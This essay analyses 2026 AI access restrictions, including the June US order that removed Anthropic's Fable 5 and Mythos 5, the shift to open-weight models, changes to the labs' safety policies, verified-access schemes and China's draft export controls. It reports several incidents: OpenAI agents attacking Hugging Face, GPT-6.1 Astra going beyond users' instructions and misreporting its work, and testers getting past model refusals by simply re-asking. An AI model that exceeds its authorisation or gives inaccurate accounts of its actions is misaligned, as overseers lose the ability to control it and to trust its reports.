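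AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to fix their software. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to create and needed only one click from the victim. Publishing a fix can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers, and the delay created by a restriction helps much less if users are slow to receive updates.

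The lag could also grow. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in a news agency report carried by Dawn that if Mythos-level models are risky, China won't want them to be open either. DeepSeek's December policy on releasing weights also suggests this. Limits on closed models might slow open developers too, by making distillation harder. In either case, the restriction would delay wider access for longer, but people would also be tempted to evade it for longer.

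### What happened in June 2026

The US order of 12 June partly tests this reasoning, because it took two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market overnight and the government lifted it 18 days later. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, not just the foreign nationals the order named. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

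Turning off both models made evasion almost impossible. If Anthropic had blocked only the foreigners it could identify, others could have lied about their nationality or borrowed an American's account. Using the figures from the earlier example, this might have cost them $1,000 or less. But with no account able to reach the models, customers could only wait or switch, unless they stole the weights.

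A provider that wanted to exclude only foreigners next time would need to know much more about its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would make an order more precise, but users could again try to evade it by lying about their nationality.

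The lawful substitutes in June were fairly good. Anthropic kept all its other models running, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done under the reported jailbreak. The Chinese company Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. One of these would probably have been enough for most everyday work, so the inequality would predict a lot of switching, some complaints and very little evasion.

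Whether switching defeated the order's purpose depends on how much harm the substitutes could do if misused. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It was even behind Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use. Someone who moved from Mythos to GLM-5.2 therefore had a much less capable tool for cyberattacks. By this measure, switching didn't defeat the order's purpose in the short time it was in force.

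But an attacker can use only the capabilities that a model's safeguards let through. Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were so strong that many users complained about them. AISI met hardly any resistance from the open models, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got round this by asking again a few times. Someone who wanted help with a break-in might well have got more help from GLM-5.2 than from Fable with its safeguards working. Restricting a well-guarded model can therefore push people towards a less capable one that rarely refuses. It is unknown how many people with bad intentions switched in June.

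A commentary from the think tank ORF Middle East goes further and argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier instead of reducing attacks, with Chinese laboratories now leading in open-weight releases. Chinese laboratories do lead in open-weight releases, but that lead didn't start in June. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was already among the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's May data. In CAISI's and AISI's tests that summer, however, the models with the strongest cyber skills were still closed American ones.

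The government also tried a milder approach. Soon after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for a new model, GPT-5.6, as Dawn reported. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes this as a request to limit the model to vetted partners. Similarly, a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval before the order ended, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

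Requiring approval harms customers less than a shutdown because some of them keep the model. It is also easier to evade, since someone else might use an approved customer's account, so it would better test how far people will go to get a restricted model. There don't seem to be public figures on how many customers the government turned down for GPT-5.6, or on whether any of them got access anyway.

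When the order ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, Fortune). Fable returned with extra filters, which passed some cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### How customers took it

Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a startup that makes AI tools for music, told Dawn that Fable had been a "game-changing model" for him, and that losing it made him realise it was "almost like a drug". He called the episode a powerful moment to see open source as an alternative, and thought the fears about Chinese models were more emotional than rational. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said that relying on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable, and that no large company now buys from only one AI provider.

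Mengad's demand for Fable sounds inelastic, but even he talked about switching, not evasion. Neither man said he had moved his business to an open model. They are only two people, and a journalist writing about growing interest in open models had good reason to quote them.

In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Andrew Ng (2026), who once led the Google Brain research team, complained that Anthropic had launched Fable with a limit on using it to build competing language models. At first the company secretly made Fable worse for users it detected doing such research. After a backlash it began telling them, but kept the limit. Ng thought these changes had made developers wonder whether to rely on any single closed provider, and that the government's order had then given other countries a strong reason to invest in alternatives. He compared this to China's chip industry, which progressed slowly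 until the United States restricted its supplies. He admitted that training frontier models is hard and that the alternatives might not succeed.

If Ng is right, a short restriction can push users to other models even after it ends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a closed model is worth $10,000 a year to a firm and the best open one $9,000, so the firm uses the closed one. Then the government cuts off the closed model for a few weeks and restores it. The firm now thinks there is a 10% chance each year of another interruption, which would cost it $15,000. That risk lowers the closed model's value by $1,500 to $8,500, so the firm switches to the open one even though no restriction is in force. A firm could get most of the same protection by staying with the closed model and keeping the open one as a backup, which may be why Michels's customers buy from several providers.

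### What the market shares show

Many users appear to have moved to open models in 2026. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. By August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House report on Chinese models that Uren summarised in November. On a similar service run by the American company Vercel, open-weight models had 54% of traffic on 25 August, after a record 62% three days earlier, according to a Xinhua report relayed by Global Times.

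The June order may not explain much of the fall on OpenRouter. It came more than five months into the period, and without monthly or daily figures, nobody can tell how much of the fall came after it. Customers also had a financial reason to switch throughout the period. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the analyst Andrew Curran remarked that it was putting pressure on the big labs' prices just as access to their models looked uncertain. The summer figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kimi K3 arrived in July, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that after 7 July Anthropic stopped including Fable in its ordinary usage limits and moved it to usage credits. Some customers may have left Fable that month because of the cost rather than fear of another order.

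The shares are also a poor measure of the whole market. They count tokens, so a cheap model used for bulk work gets a larger share than it would by revenue. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers, and the House report warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason. These two omissions skew the shares in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which has the larger effect. People who use a router have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch, so they probably switch more than most.

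The closed models' share can fall while their use grows. If OpenRouter's total traffic doubled between January and June, the three companies' own traffic would have grown by a fifth while their share fell from 55% to 33%. Single-day records are also weak evidence, because Vercel's open-weight share dropped eight points in three days.

Daily figures from just before 12 June to mid-July could separate the causes by showing whether Fable's former users moved to open models, to Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI, and whether they came back. If most of them returned within a week, the order caused a brief inconvenience, but Ng's worry about reliability would look much more serious if they stayed away even though the price was the same.

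### Companies that had already switched

The companies in the House report are the clearest evidence that price and flexibility can cause switching without any restriction. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025, eight months before the order, that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that his remark helped prompt the investigation, which began in April. Anysphere was also a target from the start, so its use of Chinese models came before the order as well.

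In a July letter to DoorDash, House investigators acknowledged that American companies may choose Chinese open-weight models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The three companies gave similar reasons and also mentioned speed. Anysphere had built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it could not have done with hosted access alone.

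DoorDash also said that, to manage the security risk, it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and accepts only secure file formats. These precautions take resources, but they make Chinese models more acceptable substitutes to cautious companies. If the precautions become routine, warnings about Chinese models will deter fewer companies.

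Since American models cost so much more, these companies had little reason to evade a limit on Fable or Mythos, at least for the work they had already moved. But a ban on Chinese open-weight models would take away the substitute they had chosen. They could evade it without needing a supplier, by continuing to run the weights they already have. Large companies that answer letters from Congress would probably comply anyway. A small firm running the same weights on its own server would save just as much per token by ignoring the ban, and would be much less likely to get caught.

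## How customers' demand shapes providers' safety rules

A provider may relax a safety rule to keep customers who could switch to another model. Providers write most of the rules for hosted models, so this pressure can weaken a restriction before anyone tries to evade it.

### How demand reaches the people who write the rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has $60 billion in annual sales and expects a new model to increase them by 10%. Every extra month of safety testing costs it about $500 million in sales. It loses more if a rival releases a similar model during that month, because some customers will switch permanently.

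Filters also cost providers money, because they block legitimate work along with attacks. In July, for example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in. Customers complain when their work is blocked, but the people a filter saves from an attack never find out. A provider that adjusts its filters in response to feedback will therefore hear far more about filters that are too strict than about filters that are too loose.

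Providers find their biggest customers the hardest to ignore. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none accounted for more than 10%. Most customers pay by usage, so Anthropic's revenue falls as soon as they send fewer requests.

### What the companies earn

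Run-rate revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. It is unaudited, and for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion by August 2026, up from $47 billion in May, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Kahn took the figures from a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources.

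Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, provided better figures on 26 October. It gives actual revenue, although Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the filing leaves the run rate blank.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
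| End of 2025 | Less than $9.3 billion a year | Run rate implied by unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | $47 billion a year | Run rate from unnamed sources |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Company filing |
| August 2026 | $65 billion a year | Run rate from unnamed sources |

Companies must have the annual figures in such a filing audited, but usually not those for part of a year. The unnamed sources seem to have been about right, since $11.56 billion a quarter comes to about $46 billion a year, very close to the run rate they gave for May.

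OpenAI has not published a comparable filing. It postponed its listing until next year and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Until it files, any run-rate figure for OpenAI will depend on what the company or unnamed insiders choose to tell journalists.

Anthropic also has large computing bills, most of which it would still owe if it stopped selling a model for safety reasons. Its deals for chips, data centres and computing capacity are worth up to $807 billion over ten years, though some are conditional, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One deal, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December, according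 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about 80% of what Anthropic earned in an average month last spring.

Anthropic could still afford a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Kahawatungu reports that its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing, so outside shareholders couldn't force them to release a model. But the founders own shares too, and they need revenue from customers to fund the next model.

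### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

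An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

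Neither promise covers a race in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival, because Anthropic wouldn't have a significant lead and couldn't claim that all its competitors were being careful. Unfortunately, that's when a promise to wait would lose Anthropic the most customers and when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

In the post introducing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. According to a RAND report it cited, protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help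 from the national security community.

The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The post doesn't give lost sales as a reason, but the policy says that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A developer that falls behind loses influence largely because its customers leave.

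Critics say the change removes the policy's main point, because a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive. Some add that if the pledge had always depended on other companies, Anthropic should have said so plainly from the start. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but many people had understandably taken the pledge as unconditional.

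In the new policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its rivals do. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

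OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

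OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This argument is incomplete but sensible, since refusing to help criminals achieves little if they can already get the same help from someone else.

Each adjustment can justify the next. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI might require an 8 when a rival releases a similar model with a 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. If another company released a model with a 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. Each step might add little risk compared with what was already on the market, but the market as a whole would have become much more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

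OpenAI's clause is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. It applies only after a rival has released something, not when OpenAI merely fears falling behind. It also requires a public announcement, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have made so far. But under the framework, OpenAI's safety reviewers are also meant to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so rivals' behaviour can affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

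### The limit on building competitors with Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it restricted customers' use of the model for research on competing language models. Andrew Ng's essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* accepts the restrictions on hacking and bioweapons but not this one. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding searches for information about search engines. He also points out that Anthropic built its business on research that others had published freely, including work by his former team at Google.

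According to Ng, Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for others to be able to make such advances in AI, an argument he thought "rang hollow". The Responsible Scaling Policy contains a longer version of this worry, written months before Fable came out. It says a model that could automate AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers would arrive very quickly. If that's right, Ng's comparison with a search engine fails, because nobody thinks a search engine could set off such a process.

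But a safety rule of this kind should also make Anthropic wary of its own research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. It is therefore trying to do what it stops its customers from doing. People who believe that Anthropic is more careful than everyone else can find this consistent, but to others it looks like a company protecting its lead.

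According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The Fable limit does roughly the reverse, because a large lab can use its own strong models for research, while a startup that wants to train a language model may have to buy research help.

The way Anthropic enforced the limit doesn't reveal its motive either. At first it secretly degraded the model's answers, which makes sense against a dangerous user who would otherwise look for a way round the filter, but also against a competitor. In response to the backlash, Anthropic changed only the part of the rule that made the product unreliable for ordinary developers, who couldn't tell whether a bad answer was deliberate.

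Fable also came with a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days, which Ng lists among the changes that worried developers. This rule has a clearer safety purpose. In April, Anthropic said it had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. Keeping data presumably helps because some misuse shows up only across many requests. It gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over a rival and probably puts off companies with confidential work.

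Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked Anthropic's talk of danger as marketing, comparing it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". As a competitor, he has his own reasons to say so. OpenAI later released a model that raises the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November, is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If researchers can buy similar help from OpenAI, Anthropic's limit mainly drives customers away from Anthropic, whatever the motive for it was.

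### A government as an unhappy customer

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as customers they may want fewer limits. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a bitter dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute continued in July, when the Pentagon official Emil Michael said of Anthropic that "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter".

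There's little reason to think Anthropic dropped the pledge as a concession to the government, even though the new Responsible Scaling Policy came out in the same month as the blacklisting. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other concerns in a separate usage policy. None of the reasons it gave for the rewrite involved the military, although it complained about a political climate hostile to regulation.

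The dispute is better evidence that a provider can refuse a powerful customer. The blacklisting didn't stop Anthropic from growing, and its run rate rose from below $9.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May. Companies wanted Claude so much that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon. Strong demand from many customers can therefore protect a rule from pressure by one of them. A smaller provider that relied on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

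Governments can also press for models to stay available. After the June order cut off access to Fable, British officials began to study how much the country would suffer if it lost the best American models, according to a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources and summarised by Kahn. They worried about productivity and about British companies being more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such a government has reason to object when a provider withholds a model, even for safety, unless the country's own companies are among the approved users.

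### Models that companies held back

Providers have also given up sales for safety several times in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April and did not begin selling Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more guardrails, until June. The delay was short, but in that time Anthropic could have sold a much stronger model than anyone else had.

Despite that restraint, the company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, from April to June. It had withheld Mythos Preview for much of the quarter and lost both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the government's order for about the last 18 days. Outsiders can't tell how much more it would have earned otherwise. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than two weeks when the order came, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

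According to The Indian Express, the share filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This is more reliable than a claim in a company blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic used the filing to understate how much it would sacrifice for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company. He adds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

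OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of its largest training runs stayed on hold for longer while it built stricter test environments and closer monitoring. One reason was that the unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, as well as before its release, so a written rule seems to have had some effect. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems again and had only recently resumed by mid-November, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg.

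OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. In tests, the model could go beyond users' instructions and report inaccurately on what it had done (Kapoor, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

An agent that touches files it shouldn't and then misreports its work is a safety problem, but it is also a defective product that no company wants to pay for. OpenAI had promoted the previous model, Astra, on its good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that in one test the model never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time. Demand pushed OpenAI towards caution, since a badly behaved successor would have disappointed the people who bought Astra for its reliability.

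Misuse is different because a customer who asks for help with an attack is happy when the model obeys, and the victim isn't a customer. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will delay a model that acts on its own, but much weaker evidence that it would delay one that was merely too useful to criminals.

No customer forced these decisions, and there's no sign that a law required them. But OpenAI could hardly have carried on as usual after its agents had broken into another company. Another incident would have invited lawsuits and regulation and frightened the businesses that let its agents into their systems. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview looks more voluntary, since it came before any comparable public disaster.

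The companies haven't published what the decisions cost them. Pausing training probably costs less at first than withdrawing a model, because customers don't lose anything they already use. The cost comes later, if a rival releases its next model first. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra revenue an improved version would have brought in.

OpenAI replaced the shelved model less than two months later, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI said the new model did better than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. It has the same "critical" cyber rating as GPT-6 Astra and is available to ordinary subscribers, with tighter filters and more monitoring. Competition may have influenced the timing, or OpenAI may simply have fixed the problem.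 An independent test of whether GPT-6.2 stays within its instructions would be much better evidence than the release date.

### Verified access as a compromise

OpenAI can sell a model with dangerous cyber skills because it sells different versions to different customers. It can give verified security firms the help they need with real attack code and still filter the model for ordinary subscribers.

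The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September is an example. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and was due to reach paying subscribers and developers within days. The strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI planned to expand defensive use later by giving access through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

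Providers can also narrow access. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests that could be either harmless or harmful. This may stop some attackers who would never have applied for verified access. It's also likely to annoy legitimate researchers whose ordinary work looks suspicious and who might not know why the model has become less helpful.

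In 2024, Anthropic described plans, still on its policy page, to vet possible partners before giving them a model with weaker safeguards. It would judge how trustworthy they were and whether their use was beneficial, and this vetting would make up for the weaker safeguards. Under its current policy, trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers.

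Verified access helps the provider keep customers it would otherwise lose, but each new approval adds some risk. Suppose every approved customer has a 0.5% chance each year of misusing the model or letting a criminal use its account, independently of the others. With 50 customers, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 22%. With 500, it's about 92%. The provider can close the account, which makes an incident less permanent than a leak of weights, but an attack may be over before the account is closed.

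Providers will face commercial pressure to approve more people. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, says OpenAI was working in November to extend Daybreak, through which verified security specialists can get tools with fewer restrictions. OpenAI could be responding to real need among defenders, demand from paying customers, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published how many people have applied for their schemes, how many they have turned down, or how long approval takes. Without these figures, it's hard to tell whether the checks are too strict or have become a formality.

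Open-source maintainers are likely to have the most trouble getting access. A security firm can show a registered business and a list of clients, while the maintainer of a small but widely used program may be a volunteer working under a pseudonym. The provider also has less financial reason to vet the volunteer. If vetting an applicant costs $500, the provider can easily absorb that for a customer who spends $1 million a year, but would lose money on someone who pays $20 a month. Thousands of companies may depend on the volunteer's code, but the provider earns nothing from that.

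There seems to be no good survey of maintainers' experience with these schemes. The clearest complaint so far from the open-source world came from Hugging Face, a company with its own security staff, after its trouble in July. A foundation could vouch for the maintainers of important projects, so that the provider would check one organisation instead of hundreds of individuals. That wouldn't help people who refuse to give their name to anyone, and the foundation would have to take some responsibility for what its members did with the model.

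## Which companies and suppliers an access rule can reach

No government can watch everyone who might use a restricted AI model, so it gives orders to the companies those people depend on. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the United States can do this on a large scale because it controls key points in the world's technology and finance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes their description of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web" and asks whether export controls on China are as powerful as that image suggests.

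A good chokepoint has three properties. Few companies supply what users need, so the enforcer has few to deal with. Those companies are hard for users to replace. The enforcer can also see whether anyone is breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three cloud companies run 90% of a banned model's traffic and obey the ban at once. If their customers can move to a host abroad in a week, the ban stops 90% of the traffic on the first day but perhaps only 10% a month later.

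Demand mainly weakens the second property. The more a model is worth to its users, the more they will pay a new supplier if the original one cuts them off. Demand also gives the original supplier a reason not to check its customers too closely.

### Model developers

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and everyone can see when they publish one. These companies are also hard to replace. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, these projects could keep the weights they already had but would need another base model for later versions.

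An access rule has to reach an open model's developer before it releases the model. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a model later would have no practical effect, because copies would still be online. Each government has direct power only over developers in its jurisdiction, and most of the best open-weight developers are in China.

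The United States was the first of the two to try controlling weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls* notes that the rule excluded open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to smuggle it. Each stronger open model, including any that DeepSeek released, would therefore reduce what the rule covered. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

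### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, including 23 in AI. It would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it is capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would require a licence.

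A developer would also need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three conditions (ChinaTalk, 2026). The first is training that used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned American rule. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The second is a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights. Four Chinese models had passed that mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

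A model can pass the second threshold and still be well below the first because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion weights, uses 95 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the threshold. If the model used all its weights for every token, it would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the threshold.

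The third condition is that a model ranks in the world's top ten when its developer exports it. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't say whose rankings count. ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree and that a model might qualify on a single narrow measure, so a developer could easily be unsure whether it needs a licence.

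The parameter threshold is clearer but easier to avoid, since a developer could keep its models just under 2 trillion parameters. Some developers would have to give up plans for much larger models to do this. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The draft would treat a model that met one of these conditions differently depending on how the developer supplied it to people abroad. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal compares several of these supply methods.

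| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft | Who controls the running copy |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls | The developer |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls | The user |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible | The developer |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence | The customer |
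| New open-weight release | Export, with an automatic licence available | Anyone |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls | Anyone |

Selling the weights to one foreign customer could therefore take more paperwork than giving them to the whole world. That would be an odd way to prevent misuse, since a company can at least check a single customer. The difference makes more sense if the ministry also wants to protect trade secrets and keep Chinese open models popular abroad. In ChinaTalk's view, some of the controls are mainly about intellectual property and others about security. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's stated aims of keeping AI controllable and encouraging open-source sharing.

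The automatic licence covers only restricted technology. If officials decided that a model was a prohibited hacking tool, its developer apparently couldn't publish the weights under any licence. It isn't clear how they would classify a general model that was very good at hacking. ChinaTalk points out that exempting weights that are already public also gives developers a reason to publish before the final rules take effect.

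### Registration, and what happened after 15 November

One part of the announcement took effect immediately and has required companies, since 16 October, to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. They must also register exports that were already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering isn't the same as getting a licence, and is meant to show the ministry what companies are exporting and guard against risks. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may mean open-source releases.

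DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then released models as open source and licensed them overseas, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The Chinese technology site took this from the social media account of a state broadcaster, which had good reason to make the process look easy. Still, the companies did publish, so registration evidently wasn't a ban in practice.

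The ministry stopped taking comments on 15 November. There seems to have been no final catalogue by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal. Companies have to keep registering until the final version takes effect. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing has not yet stopped the flow of open models but is making clear that it could.

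Foreign demand gives Chinese developers a reason to leave China, but they can't count on escaping its rules by moving their headquarters. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The deal was undone after Chinese authorities reviewed it. The new registration rule also requires companies to report any change to foreign control.

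### Did the draft change what developers released?

Some Chinese developers became more cautious that autumn with the models they released after the draft. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without its weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

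The draft does not fully explain Alibaba's change of mind. Webster wrote in July that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. It then promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, so it had changed its mind before without a new rule. The draft would also have let Alibaba publish with an automatic licence, unless officials considered the model a prohibited tool.

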